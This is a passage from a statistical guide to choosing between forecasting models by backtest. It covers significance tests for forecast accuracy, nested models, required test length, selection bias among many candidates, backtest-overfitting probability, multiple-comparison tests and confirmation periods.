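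A simpler test can be done in a spreadsheet. The tester divides the differences into, say, five consecutive blocks, averages each block, and runs an ordinary t-test on the five averages. In the survey example, the t-statistic is 2.15, below the significance threshold of 2.78. But this test misses more real differences than the fixed-smoothing test. In simulations with 1,000 one-step forecasts and a real difference in accuracy, it detected the difference 57 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the fixed-smoothing test. With 75 forecasts, both detected it about 12 or 13 percent of the time.

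Forecasts of extreme outcomes need even longer tests. The score rewards a narrow interval on every date but penalises it only on the few dates when the actual value falls outside it. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) argues that the number of misses is the real sample size. In one of its simulations, with 250 forecasts and a nominal miss rate of 1 percent, the Diebold-Mariano test favoured the narrower interval in 12 percent of samples, which the paper attributes to distortion in the test.

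Two candidates may differ in accuracy even when the difference in their errors is not statistically significant. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two sets of neural networks with the naive forecast on 966 trading days of the S&P 500 share index. The networks had slightly larger errors, but the differences were not significant (test statistics of 1.35 and 1.15). The paper rightly concludes that the test was too weak to show a difference, rather than that the networks matched the naive forecast.

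### When one model contains the other

Many backtests compare a model with a simpler version of itself. The Los Angeles regression, for example, becomes the naive forecast if yesterday's index has a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0. Statisticians call such models nested, and the usual thresholds don't apply to them.

*Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* (Clark and McCracken, 2009) explains why. If the larger model's extra inputs are useless, their true coefficients are zero, and with the true coefficients both models would make identical forecasts. Every difference in loss would then be zero, and so would the variance of those differences. In practice the differences are nonzero only because the coefficients are estimates. As the data grow, the numerator and denominator of the DM ratio shrink towards zero together, and the ratio does not converge to a normal distribution.

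One alternative statistic is

MSE-F = P × (MSE of the small model − MSE of the large model) / MSE of the large model,

where MSE is the mean squared error. Its distribution isn't standard either, so Clark and McCracken obtain the threshold from a bootstrap. The bootstrap generates many artificial series in which the models are equally good and records how large the statistic becomes by chance.

"Equally good" can mean that the extra inputs have no predictive value, which is the usual hypothesis, or that including them leaves the expected forecast error unchanged. These differ because an input with a little predictive value can still make forecasts worse, since its coefficient has to be estimated. With T training observations and k extra inputs, estimation adds about kσ²/T to the expected squared error one step ahead, where σ² is the variance of the unpredictable noise. Leaving the inputs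 out adds the variance they would have explained. With 100 observations, one extra input therefore has to explain variance equal to more than about 1 percent of σ² to be worth including. If it explains only 0.5 percent, a test of the usual hypothesis would eventually reject it, correctly, but forecasts would still be better without the input.

Clark and McCracken adapt their bootstrap to test for equal accuracy at the sample size actually used. With an expanding window, the break-even point falls as training data accumulate. If the test has as many forecast origins as the first training set has observations, the average break-even point is about 69 percent (ln 2) of the fixed-window figure.

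Giacomini and White (2006) also ask which method forecasts better with estimated coefficients, but their test takes into account the information available when the forecast is made. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, use a typical version, which checks whether the average difference in loss is zero and whether the latest difference helps predict the next. If model A is better every winter and model B is better every summer by the same amount, their average losses are equal, so the Diebold-Mariano test has no average difference to detect. The Giacomini-White test can detect the seasonal pattern, which a forecaster could use to switch models twice a year.

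This approach works for nested models because each refit on a fixed-length window uses the same amount of data, so estimation error in the coefficients never disappears. The theory does not cover expanding windows, for which Clark and McCracken designed their method.

### How much test data is enough

In *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, Ashley (2003) worked out how long a test must be. He simulated pairs of error series with equal variances and recorded the ratio of sample variances that only 5 percent of the pairs exceeded. The table gives his thresholds for normally distributed errors.

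| Correlation between the models' errors | Autocorrelation of each model's errors | 10 forecasts | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.18 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.77 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.84 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.16 |

With ten independent errors per model, the better model's error variance has to be at least 69 percent lower than the other's for the difference to be significant. With 80 errors, it has to be at least 31 percent lower, or 15 percent lower if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Ashley concludes that detecting a 20 percent reduction typically takes more than 100 forecasts, though fewer are enough when the models' errors are very similar.

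Even these figures are optimistic for planning a test, because the test will detect a true reduction equal to the threshold only about half the time. For normal errors without autocorrelation, a standard approximation is that an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction requires about 500 × (1 − ρ²) forecasts, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. That is about 375 forecasts at a correlation of 0.5 and 95 at 0.9.

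One of Ashley's examples uses 96 quarterly forecasts of US share prices. A time-series model had a mean squared error 16 percent lower than a no-change forecast and 8 percent lower than a constant-growth forecast. Even with 24 years of forecasts, the first reduction was significant only at the 6 percent level and the second only at the 22 percent level.

In Ashley's other example, a result that seems to contradict the table depended partly on one quarter. Two models of the US wheat market differed only in whether they used Kansas City or Chicago prices. Over only 16 quarters, the Kansas City model forecast domestic consumption with a mean squared error 19 percent lower, and a bootstrap test found this reduction significant at between the 0.3 and 3 percent levels. But both models had made a very large error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the reduction was 15 percent and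 the typical significance level rose to 8 percent. Ashley takes this as a reason to plot the errors before testing them, and to distrust any result that seems too good for the amount of data.

### How well backtests choose

Few backtests have several hundred forecasts, so most choices between models are based on differences that are not statistically significant. Studies that compare the chosen model with the others on later data show how much accuracy is lost by choosing this way.

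In the study of 3,111 series by Cerqueira and colleagues, the chosen model was seldom the best but usually came close. The clearest difference was between using a single split, which led to a typical loss of 0.58 percent, and averaging several tests, which kept the loss to 0.35 percent or less with every method. On series with fewer than 1,000 observations, the loss was 2.25 percent with the single split and between 1.28 and 1.70 percent with the other methods. Averaging the models' ranks instead of their errors, to limit the effect of one bad period, made little difference.

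Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, used 12 more varied methods, from the naive forecast to ARIMA, on 998 monthly series. They compared four ways to choose a method for each series:

- the smallest one-step error within the training data;
- the smallest one-step error in a rolling-origin backtest;
- the smallest backtest error at each horizon, with a separate choice for each;
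- the smallest backtest error averaged over all 18 horizons.

One study tested rules for choosing a forecasting method for each series. It applied each rule to every possible pool of two or more methods and compared the results with using one method for all the series. In small pools whose methods made fairly different errors, choosing by average backtest error did better than a single method in 88 percent of pools, while choosing by fit to the training data did better in only 28 percent.

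Choosing a model separately for each horizon usually gave worse results than choosing by average error over horizons, even though separate choices match the test to the task more closely. The likely reason is noise, since at the first selection date the backtest had only about 25 errors at the 18-month horizon, and these overlapped heavily. Seasonal series were an exception, with separate choices giving the best results. A forecaster with few origins should therefore probably average over the horizons that matter, and choose separately only if the ranking changes clearly and consistently with the horizon.

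Choosing a method for each series individually brought only small gains overall. The median percentage error was 7.2 percent with this approach, 7.4 percent with one method for all series and 7.6 percent with a simple average of the methods. Knowing in advance which method would do best on each series would have reduced the error to 5.3 percent, but that was not a realistic target because the method that turns out best owes part of its success to luck.

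Choosing worked best when the methods kept roughly the same ranking over time. On the most stable quarter of the series, the median error was 5.4 percent with individual choices and 5.9 percent with the average. On the rest, it was 8.3 percent with both. This is a reason to check whether the leader in the first half of a backtest also leads in the second half.

### Whether to require significance

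A cautious forecaster might keep the simpler model unless the more complex one is significantly better. Costantini and Kunst tested this policy on simulated series of 50 and 100 values. The simpler model was a first-order autoregression, which forecasts from the last value, and the more complex one also used the last forecast error. Under each policy they compared, they chose a model by backtesting both on the second half of the series, then forecast the next value.

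Picking the model with the lower backtest error was hard to beat. Requiring significance at the 5 percent level helped when the simpler model was true or nearly true, especially with 50 values, but it made forecasts worse across much of the range of processes tested. The worst policies used either the Giacomini-White test or the Diebold-Mariano test with normal thresholds, which are wrong for nested models. Both often kept the simpler model even when the last error was clearly useful for forecasting.

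The results were less one-sided when neither model matched the process that generated the data. With series of 100 values from more complicated processes, requiring significance generally helped a little. On 100-value series simulated from a nonlinear model of US output, it improved the forecast in 123 of 1,000 cases and worsened it in 122. The paper concludes that the test reduced accuracy on data resembling British inflation, but in its own table the test lowered the mean squared error from 0.183 to 0.181 with 100 values and from 0.191 to 0.183 with 200.

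A 5 percent test suits a decision in which wrongly adopting the new model would be much worse than wrongly rejecting it, as it may be when switching means rewriting software or retraining staff. If neither model is in use yet and both cost the same to run, the forecaster has no reason to favour either beforehand and should take the one with the lower error. In the simulations, choosing by lower error was roughly equivalent to a test at the 20 percent level.

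### Backtests or information criteria

Some economists would not use a backtest for this choice at all. In a 2015 journal article, Diebold defended full-sample comparisons partly because backtests waste data, since they test the models on only part of it. Comparing models by Akaike's information criterion (AIC), for example, uses every observation both to fit the models and to evaluate them.

Theoretical work supports this view. According to Costantini and Kunst, Inoue and Kilian showed in 2006 that choosing by backtest error becomes comparable to choosing by AIC as the series grows, if the test period is a fixed share of the data, so the backtest takes more work to reach much the same result. Inoue and Kilian also found that the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC, chose better than a backtest for a wide range of simulated processes. Costantini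 and Kunst's own simulations partly agree. In the simplest design, AIC was the strongest alternative to the backtest and improved relative to it with 100 values. On the inflation data with 100 values, AIC's mean squared error was 3 percent lower than the backtest's.

However, these results assume that the process doesn't change and, in most cases, that one candidate describes it well. On the nonlinear output data, where neither candidate was right, AIC's mean squared error was 1.6 percent higher than the backtest's with 100 values and equal to it with 200. Giacomini and White say that a backtest's focus on the later data becomes an advantage if the process changes slowly. AIC also cannot compare models from different families, or evaluate a refitting schedule, a reporting delay or a forecaster's judgement.

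Evidence from real series is mixed on whether to choose models by their held-out errors. Fildes and Petropoulos cite one study in which information criteria chose better than held-out data among exponential-smoothing models, and another, on different data, in which choosing by held-out errors worked better than choosing by errors within the training data. Their own results for choosing by in-sample fit were poor, but their rule had no penalty for extra parameters, so those results aren't evidence against AIC.

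AIC and backtesting work well together. AIC can choose the details within a model family, such as the number of lags in an autoregression, at each refit inside the backtest. The backtest then compares the families. This saves computation and uses each method for the comparison it handles best.

### What to do about a near tie

Before running the test, the forecaster should decide what size of difference is too small to matter. A retailer might decide that a 2 percent reduction in error would not change its stock levels. If the whole confidence interval lies within 2 percent of zero, the candidates are tied for practical purposes. If the interval runs from −10 to 15 percent, the test is inconclusive, and adding earlier origins or similar series may help. With more than two candidates, the usual intervals and thresholds overstate the evidence that the leading candidate is better.

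When more data are not available, the simplest choice is the candidate that takes less computation and is easier to check. It usually also has fewer coefficients to estimate, which helps when data are short. In the S&P 500 comparison, that candidate is the naive forecast, which needs no training.

The other option is to average the forecasts. If two unbiased forecasts have the same error variance σ² and error correlation ρ, their average has an error variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. That is 25 percent lower than either forecast's variance at a correlation of 0.5, but only 5 percent lower at 0.9. Averaging can also help when one forecast is better than the other. At a correlation of 0.5, the average is more accurate than the better forecast as long as the worse one's RMSE is less than 30 percent higher. At 0.9, the worse one's RMSE must be less than 5 percent higher.

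Averaging helps most when the candidates' errors are very different, which is also when the candidates are hardest to rank with the test. It helps little when the errors are nearly the same. In the twelve-value example, averaging the two forecasts three steps ahead gives a mean absolute error of 5.00, the same as the naive forecast alone, because both forecasts missed in the same direction at five of the six origins.

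In Zanotti's retail study, an average of the two most accurate models had a scaled error of 1.478 on the weekly sales data, against 1.554 for the best single model. On the daily Walmart data, the average scored 0.741 and the best single model 0.739, so averaging gained nothing and took almost four times as much computing time. In both comparisons, the models were picked with hindsight, from the same results that the study reports.

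Zanotti also averaged the forecasts of the two fastest models. On the weekly data these were XGBoost, with an error of 1.898, and a linear regression, with an error of 6.535. The averaged forecast had an error of 5.694, three times that of XGBoost alone. It is better to leave a model out of the average if it did clearly worse than the others in the backtest.

Equal weights are usually good enough for combining the candidates' forecasts. In theory, the more accurate forecast should get more weight, but the forecaster would have to estimate the weights from the same errors that didn't show which candidate was better. Mistakes in the estimated weights often reduce accuracy more than the ideal weights would improve it, which researchers call the forecast combination puzzle.

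Averaging forecasts is most attractive when there is too little history to choose a method well. Fildes and Petropoulos tested their rules on 251 products from a British maker of household and personal-care goods, with only 40 months of data for each. The median error was 27.8 percent using a simple average of the methods, 29.3 percent using a separately chosen method for each product, and 31.4 percent using one method for all products.

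## Why the best score among many candidates is too good

When a forecaster compares a hundred candidates, the one with the lowest error is probably both good and lucky, and the luck will not carry over to later forecasts. The winner's score is therefore too low an estimate of its later error, even if every forecast in the backtest used only data available when it was made. Selection bias is the average amount by which the score is too low.

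### The size of the bias

Suppose N candidates all have the same true error μ. The backtest gives each one a score of μ plus noise, which is normal with standard error s and independent between candidates. The expected value of the lowest score is

μ − s × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal values.

For two values a and b, the maximum is (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2. The first term averages zero. The difference a − b is normal with a variance of 2, so its absolute value averages 2/√π, and m(2) = 1/√π ≈ 0.56. For larger N, the chance that all the values fall below x is Φ(x)ᴺ, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and numerical integration then gives the mean of the maximum.

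The next table shows the results for candidates with a true MAE of 10 and a standard error of 0.5.

| Candidates | m(N) | Upper bound √(2 ln N) | Best score, independent noise | Best score, noise correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 9.72 | 9.91 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 9.23 | 9.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 8.75 | 9.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 8.38 | 9.49 |

If 100 independent candidates all have a true error of 10 and their scores have a standard error of 0.5, the best one appears to have an error of 8.75, 12.5 percent below its true error. If the naive forecast also has a true error of 10 and scores exactly that, the winner looks like a clear improvement on it. A standard error of 0.5 is not unusually large. When forecast errors are normal with an MAE of 10, reducing it to 0.5 takes about 230 independent forecasts.

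The bound √(2 ln N) on m(N) is easy to derive. For any positive t, exp(t × m(N)) is at most the expected value of exp(t × maximum), which is at most N × exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives m(N) ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N).

A longer test reduces the bias. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent forecasts, so quadrupling that number halves the standard error.

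### Noise that the candidates share

Candidates forecast the same dates, so an unusually hard month raises all their errors. If the noise has a correlation of ρ between candidates, we can split it into a shared part with variance ρs² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)s². The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins. The bias is therefore s√(1 − ρ) × m(N). At a correlation of 0.9, this is about a third of the bias with independent noise, and the best of 100 candidates has an average score of 9.60. The shared noise still makes the winner's score uncertain, because the whole test period may have been easy or hard.

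Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured how much difference this makes in practice, using ordinary tables of data rather than time series. Their program, Orcetra, tries many models on a table and keeps the best. It originally scored every model on the test data and reported the best score, while the two rival programs used the test data only once. Orcetra beat both rivals on 57.1 percent of 513 datasets.

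For the classification datasets, the bound suggested that picking the best of about 40 models could inflate accuracy by 1.30 percentage points. Zhang and Zhao then ran the search again and recorded the best test score and the test score of the model that scored best on separate validation data. The difference averaged 0.27 points, about a fifth of the bound.

Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the gap to shared test rows. The bound is also about a quarter higher than the exact m(N) for 40 candidates. The two figures also use slightly different baselines. The bound compares the best score with the average model's true accuracy, whereas the measurement compares it with a model already chosen for its good validation results.

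The bias averaged 0.27 points, but it was zero on two thirds of the datasets and reached 3.25 points on one. Changing only the selection rule lowered Orcetra's win rate by 4.8 points. The full correction lowered it by about 25 points, mostly because Orcetra had been using about twice its allotted computing time. Comparisons of automated searches should therefore check both the computing time and the data each search used.

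You can also allow for correlation by replacing N with a smaller, effective number of candidates. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, divides N² by the sum of the squared entries in the candidates' correlation matrix. For ten families of ten nearly identical models, this gives a sensible answer of about 10. But if every pair of candidates has a correlation of 0.9, it gives 1.2 for both 100 and 10,000 candidates, even though the bias in the example above grows from 0.40 to 0.61. Nikolopoulos does not claim that the formula works for every pattern of correlation, and it is safest when the candidates fall into clear families.

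### Luck and real differences

Real differences between candidates reduce the bias. With two candidates whose true errors are both 10, the winner's score is 0.28 too low on average. If the second candidate's true error is 11, the winner's score is only 0.10 too low on average, because the better candidate usually wins without luck. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that, in general, unequal candidates cannot produce more bias than equal ones with the same noise.

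How much of the winner's lead is real depends on how much the candidates truly differ. Suppose their true errors are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, and the backtest adds independent noise with standard error s. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

τ² / (τ² + s²).

If τ and s are both 0.5 and the average true error is 10, the best of 100 candidates scores about 8.23 and has a true error of about 9.11. Half its lead over the average was luck, but it is still much better than a candidate picked at random. If τ is only 0.1, with s unchanged, the winner scores about 8.72 and has a true error of 9.95, so it is barely better than a random pick. The two winning scores are close enough that a tester who saw only the winner's score could not tell which case applied.

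Testing several models is still worthwhile despite selection bias, and picking the one with the lowest score is usually the best way to choose. But that score needs correcting before anyone uses it to plan stock or claim an improvement.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

The formulas above require an estimate of the noise and its correlation. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, avoid this by repeating the selection on different parts of the same backtest. They call the method combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. They designed it for trading strategies, but it works for forecast errors too:

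1. Put the errors in a table with one row for each date and one column for each candidate.
2. Cut the table into an even number of consecutive blocks of equal length.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. Four blocks give 6 ways, and sixteen give 12,870.
4. For each choice, find the candidate with the lowest average error in the chosen half.
5. Rank that candidate against all the others in the remaining half.

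The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the candidate that scores best in the half used for selection ranks below the median in the other half.

Take three candidates with these average errors in four blocks:

| Candidate | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.0 |
| B | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |

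There are six splits:

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Blocks used to check | Winner's error there | Winner's rank there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A | 3, 4 | 6 | last |
| 1, 3 | B | 2, 4 | 3.9 | first |
| 1, 4 | B | 2, 3 | 3.9 | first |
| 2, 3 | B | 1, 4 | 3.9 | first |
| 2, 4 | B | 1, 3 | 3.9 | first |
| 3, 4 | C | 1, 2 | 6 | last |

The winner ranks last in two of the six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting is one third. This is no better than picking at random, since a random pick from three candidates comes last one third of the time. With many candidates, a random pick falls below the median about half the time.

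#### The objection about time order

Only one split follows time order, choosing on blocks 1 and 2 and checking on blocks 3 and 4, and it is one of the two failures. A forecaster choosing at the end of block 2 would have picked A and got the worst results of the three. The four successful splits all mix early and late blocks, so the selection uses data from later conditions that the forecaster could not have seen. For a series that changes, the method can therefore make selection look safer than it is.

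This objection applies only to the choice between candidates. If the errors come from a rolling-origin backtest, each model was fitted only to earlier data, and rearranging the errors afterwards does not change that. Bailey and colleagues also keep the dates within each block in order, which preserves short-term patterns. A single split in time order gives only one success or failure, which is weak evidence of how reliable the selection is.

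A reasonable compromise is to run the method and also choose in time order, which means picking the candidate with the lowest average error so far at several dates and checking each choice on the next block. In the example, A has the lowest average error after one, two and three blocks. It comes first in block 2 but last in blocks 3 and 4, so two of the three choices fail. When the two approaches disagree like this, the series has probably changed, and the forecaster should give more weight to the choices made in time order.

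#### How to read the result

Bailey and colleagues tested the method on a simulated random walk of 1,000 daily prices. They searched 8,800 trading rules that differed in the day of the month to buy or sell, the holding period and similar settings. The best rule had an annualized Sharpe ratio (the average return above a safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns) of 1.27, which would be very good for a real strategy. The probability of overfitting was 55 percent, about what chance would give. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13 percent.

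Bailey and colleagues suggest that a customary approach would be to reject a model if the probability is above 5 percent. That threshold is too strict for most forecasting problems. If all the candidates are good and nearly equal, their ranking is mostly noise and the probability will be high, but choosing the wrong one adds little error. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that the probability can be high among skilful strategies. A forecaster should also compare the chosen model's error in the other half with that of the best candidate there.

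The result also depends on the tester listing the candidates honestly. Leaving out failed candidates makes the probability too low. Adding hopeless ones does too, because the winner then easily ranks above the median. Using the probability to choose a model would also defeat its purpose, since the tester would then be selecting for a value that is low by luck.

### Tests for many candidates

The pairwise tests described earlier assume that the tester chose the pair before seeing the results. If 20 independent candidates are all exactly as good as the naive forecast, and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing significantly better, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

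The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, a 5 percent level becomes 0.25 percent, which raises the one-sided threshold from 1.64 to 2.81 standard errors. The correction is safe, but it is too strict when the candidates are similar.

White's Reality Check, published in 2000, accounts for their similarity. It tests whether any candidate is truly better than a benchmark, such as the naive forecast. The tester subtracts each candidate's average loss from the benchmark's and takes the largest difference. To find out how large it could be by luck, the tester resamples blocks of dates with replacement, using the same dates for every candidate to preserve the correlations between them. In each resample, the tester recalculates each candidate's average difference, subtracts its original average difference so that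 every candidate equals the benchmark on average, and records the largest result. The p-value is the share of resamples in which this result is at least as large as the largest difference in the original data.

The best of 100 independent candidates must beat the benchmark by about 3.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the candidates' differences from the benchmark have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, about 2.4 standard errors is enough.

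The Reality Check treats every candidate as equal to the benchmark when it resamples, so very poor candidates that had no chance of winning the real test can win in the resamples. This raises the threshold, so adding bad, erratic models can make the test miss a good one. Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, from 2005, divides each candidate's difference from the benchmark by its own standard error, so that erratic candidates no longer dominate. It also keeps clearly inferior candidates inferior in the resamples. With P forecasts, a candidate is clearly inferior if it trails the benchmark by more than √(2 ln ln P) standard errors, or 1.85 for 250 forecasts. Hansen's test is usually the better choice for a long list of candidates of mixed quality.

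Unlike those two tests, the model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason published in 2011, doesn't require a benchmark. The procedure starts with all the candidates and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the forecaster removes the candidate with the worst average loss relative to its standard error and tests the rest again, stopping when the test no longer rejects. In long backtests, a final set built at the 90 percent level contains the best candidate at least 90 percent of the time. A short or noisy backtest may leave almost every candidate in the set, and the forecaster can then treat them as nearly tied.

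Nikolopoulos points out that the Reality Check and Hansen's test both assume the researcher knows how many candidates there were. This is often untrue in machine learning, where one result leads to the next idea. He suggests running the entire search on artificial series that contain nothing to predict. A forecaster could simulate a few hundred random walks with the same volatility as the real series, repeat the search on each, and record how far the winner beats the naive forecast. If many of these leads are at least as large as the real winner's, the real lead is not evidence of skill. The method accounts for automated tuning without a count of the candidates, but it multiplies the computing time by the number of simulations. It also can't include ideas that a person had after looking at the real data.

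### Searching over the backtest's own settings

A tester can also get a lucky result by changing the backtest while keeping the same type of model. Trying several training windows and reporting only the best result is a search over candidates.

Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, measured how often significance tests report a false difference when someone tries several window sizes and keeps the most significant result. They simulated series of 200 observations with no real difference to find, so a test at the 5 percent level should report one about 5 percent of the time. Trying every window from 30 to 170 observations raised that rate to between 17.5 and 25.3 percent, depending on the test. With only five windows, it was still above 13 percent. The problem did not disappear in much longer series.

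These rates are far lower than the chance of at least one false result in 141 independent tests, which would be over 99 percent, because neighbouring windows use nearly the same data. But they are still high enough to make a published result doubtful if the study doesn't explain its window length. Rossi and Inoue list studies of monthly exchange rates that used windows of 93, 120 and 216 observations.

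Their solution is to search openly and raise the threshold. For two models that are not nested, and windows between 15 and 85 percent of the sample, the largest test statistic has to exceed 2.75 instead of the usual 1.96. To check whether the result holds for most windows rather than for one, the tester can instead average the absolute values of the statistics over all the windows and use a threshold of 1.74.

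An open search over many windows can also find evidence that a single window misses. Rossi and Inoue compared two economic models of exchange rates with a random walk. With a 120-month window, a model based on interest rates was significantly better than the random walk only for Canada and Italy. The corrected test over many windows gave stronger evidence for the economic models, mostly because of the shorter windows. Shorter windows may have helped because the relationships changed over time, which makes old data less useful.

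The same applies to the first origin, the step between origins, the error measure and the decision to exclude an unusual month. A tester should choose these before seeing any scores, or treat each version as another candidate. The tester can also show the results for every reasonable setting, which is often more useful to a reader than a corrected p-value.

### How winners did afterwards

The clearest evidence comes from trading strategies, because people test many of them and then record how they perform. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 strategies that users had written and backtested on Quantopian, an online platform, each with at least six months of later data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the larger the gap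 between its backtest and its later results.

The first figure overstates the problem, because six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio precisely. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or 1.4 for six months. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing them exactly would explain only about 11 percent of the variation in six-month results. The link with the number of backtests is better evidence of selection bias, because short later records alone would not produce it.

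Professionals' backtests have also proved unreliable. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) examined 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks had developed and sold. Their Sharpe ratios fell by a median of 73 percent between the backtest and live use. *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* (LeCompte) reports a median ratio of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live use between 2005 and 2015.

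Selection bias could explain the whole decline, but only if banks tried a very large number of variants. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports an average backtest length of 10.7 years, which implies a standard error of about 0.31 in the ratio. To get a backtested ratio of 1.20 from a strategy with a true ratio of 0.31, a bank would have had to pick the best of more than 300 independent variants, or far more if the variants were similar. Some of the decline probably had other causes, such as trading costs, the financial crisis, or competitors using the same strategies.

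#### Series that are easier to predict

Returns are an extreme case because so little of their variation is predictable. That makes τ small compared with s, so nearly all of a winner's lead is luck. Sales, electricity demand and air quality have strong patterns that some models capture and others miss, so more of the lead is real. This is consistent with the study by Cerqueira and colleagues, where choosing by backtest led to only small losses. However, many of their models were probably almost equally good, which would also keep the losses small.

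Kaggle, a website that hosts forecasting contests, shows entrants their scores on a public part of the test data during a contest, but uses a private part to decide the winner. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of these contests, finds that public and private scores generally move together as entrants improve their models, but it calls the M5 forecasting contest a classic case where the two diverged drastically.

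M5 entrants forecast daily sales of Walmart products for two periods of 28 days, one public and one private. Many found that they could improve their public score by multiplying all their forecasts by a constant. According to a participant's account, *kaggle m5 accuracy final blog* (2020), constants above 1 worked best on the public data, but constants below 1 worked best on the private data. The entrants had learned that sales in the public period were higher than their models had forecast, which did not help them forecast the private period. The scores also diverged because the organisers published the sales for the public period before the contest ended, so late entries could score well on it without forecasting anything.

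The M5 case shows that even when data have a strong signal, a backtest cannot reliably settle every choice among models. Sales have clear weekly and seasonal patterns, so a backtest can rule out a model that ignores them. But whether a small adjustment to the overall level helps depends on a single month's conditions, and 28 days of data for thousands of products amount to little more than one observation of that level. Ma and Fildes similarly question whether the winning approach would do as well in other test periods.

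Xue (2026), in *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting*, directly measured the effect of searching more widely. The study trained 96 models on a synthetic series, chose the one with the lowest backtest error, and scored it on a later period in which the relationships between the inputs had changed. The figures are average mean squared errors over repeated random draws of candidates:

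| Candidates searched | Winner's backtest error | Winner's later error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.760 |
| 16 | not given | 0.606 |
| 96 | 0.0375 | 0.633 |

Searching the first 16 candidates gave a real improvement because it eliminated poor models. After that, the backtest error kept falling but the later error rose slightly, which suggests that a wider search can favour models that depend on temporary patterns. Most of the gap between the two errors must come from the deliberate change in conditions, since selection bias alone could hardly multiply an error by 17. On German electricity prices, searching all 96 models reduced the backtest error to 0.284, while the later error was 0.399.

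### Keeping a log

Every correction for selection depends on knowing what the tester tried. A log should list every candidate scored, even those later abandoned, with its settings and its error at each date. White's and Hansen's tests require the errors by date, as does estimating the probability of overfitting. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) complain in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that financial analysts and academics rarely report how many configurations they tried, which leaves investors unable to judge the result.

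Settings tried by automated tuning also count as candidates. A program that tries 10 settings for each of 20 models produces 200 candidates, even if the tester sees only 20 scores. When a search uses each result to decide what to try next, Bailey and colleagues recommend including only its final result in their overfitting calculation, because the intermediate steps were never seriously considered for selection.

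Even a complete log misses some choices. The winner of Quantopian's first contest admitted on the platform's forum that he had found his stocks by searching the web for lists of the backtest period's best performers. His log would have shown very few trials. This hindsight is a form of leakage, and selection makes leakage worse because the candidates that benefit most from it tend to win.

### Nesting the selection

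Nested selection makes the choice of model part of the procedure under test. At each origin, the tester chooses the candidate with the lowest error so far, uses it to forecast the next period, and records the error. The average of these errors estimates the error of the whole procedure without selection bias, because each candidate is chosen before the error of its forecast is known.

In the four-block example, a forecaster who chose by past error after each block would have picked A every time and had errors of 2, 6 and 6 in the next three blocks. The average of those errors, 4.67, is the nested figure. It is a better guide to what this way of choosing would have achieved than 3.9, B's average over the whole backtest and the lowest of any candidate. A forecaster who used B throughout would have done better.

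Nesting the selection inside the backtest often needs no extra fitting, because a rolling-origin backtest already produces every candidate's forecast at every origin. The tester can save these forecasts and repeat the choice at each origin, using only the errors known by then. For example, the error of a twelve-month forecast made in June cannot be used until the following June. The early choices rest on few errors, so the tester should reserve some initial origins for selection only.

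Nested selection does not correct the bias that arises when the tester draws up the list of candidates after studying the whole series. If a model is on the list because someone noticed that it handled last winter well, its score for last winter will overstate its accuracy under any scheme.

### A confirmation period

The remedy is to set aside the most recent data before starting. The tester develops and chooses a candidate using the earlier data (the selection period), then scores only that candidate on the later data (the confirmation period). The confirmation score has no selection bias, regardless of how many candidates competed, as long as the tester didn't use it to make the choice.

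The tester should expect the chosen model's error to rise on the confirmation data. If the best of 100 candidates scored 8.75 in the backtest but its true error is 10, its confirmation score should be near 10, which does not mean that the model has failed. To judge the model fairly, the tester should compare its confirmation score with the scores of the naive forecast and the method already in use over the same dates.

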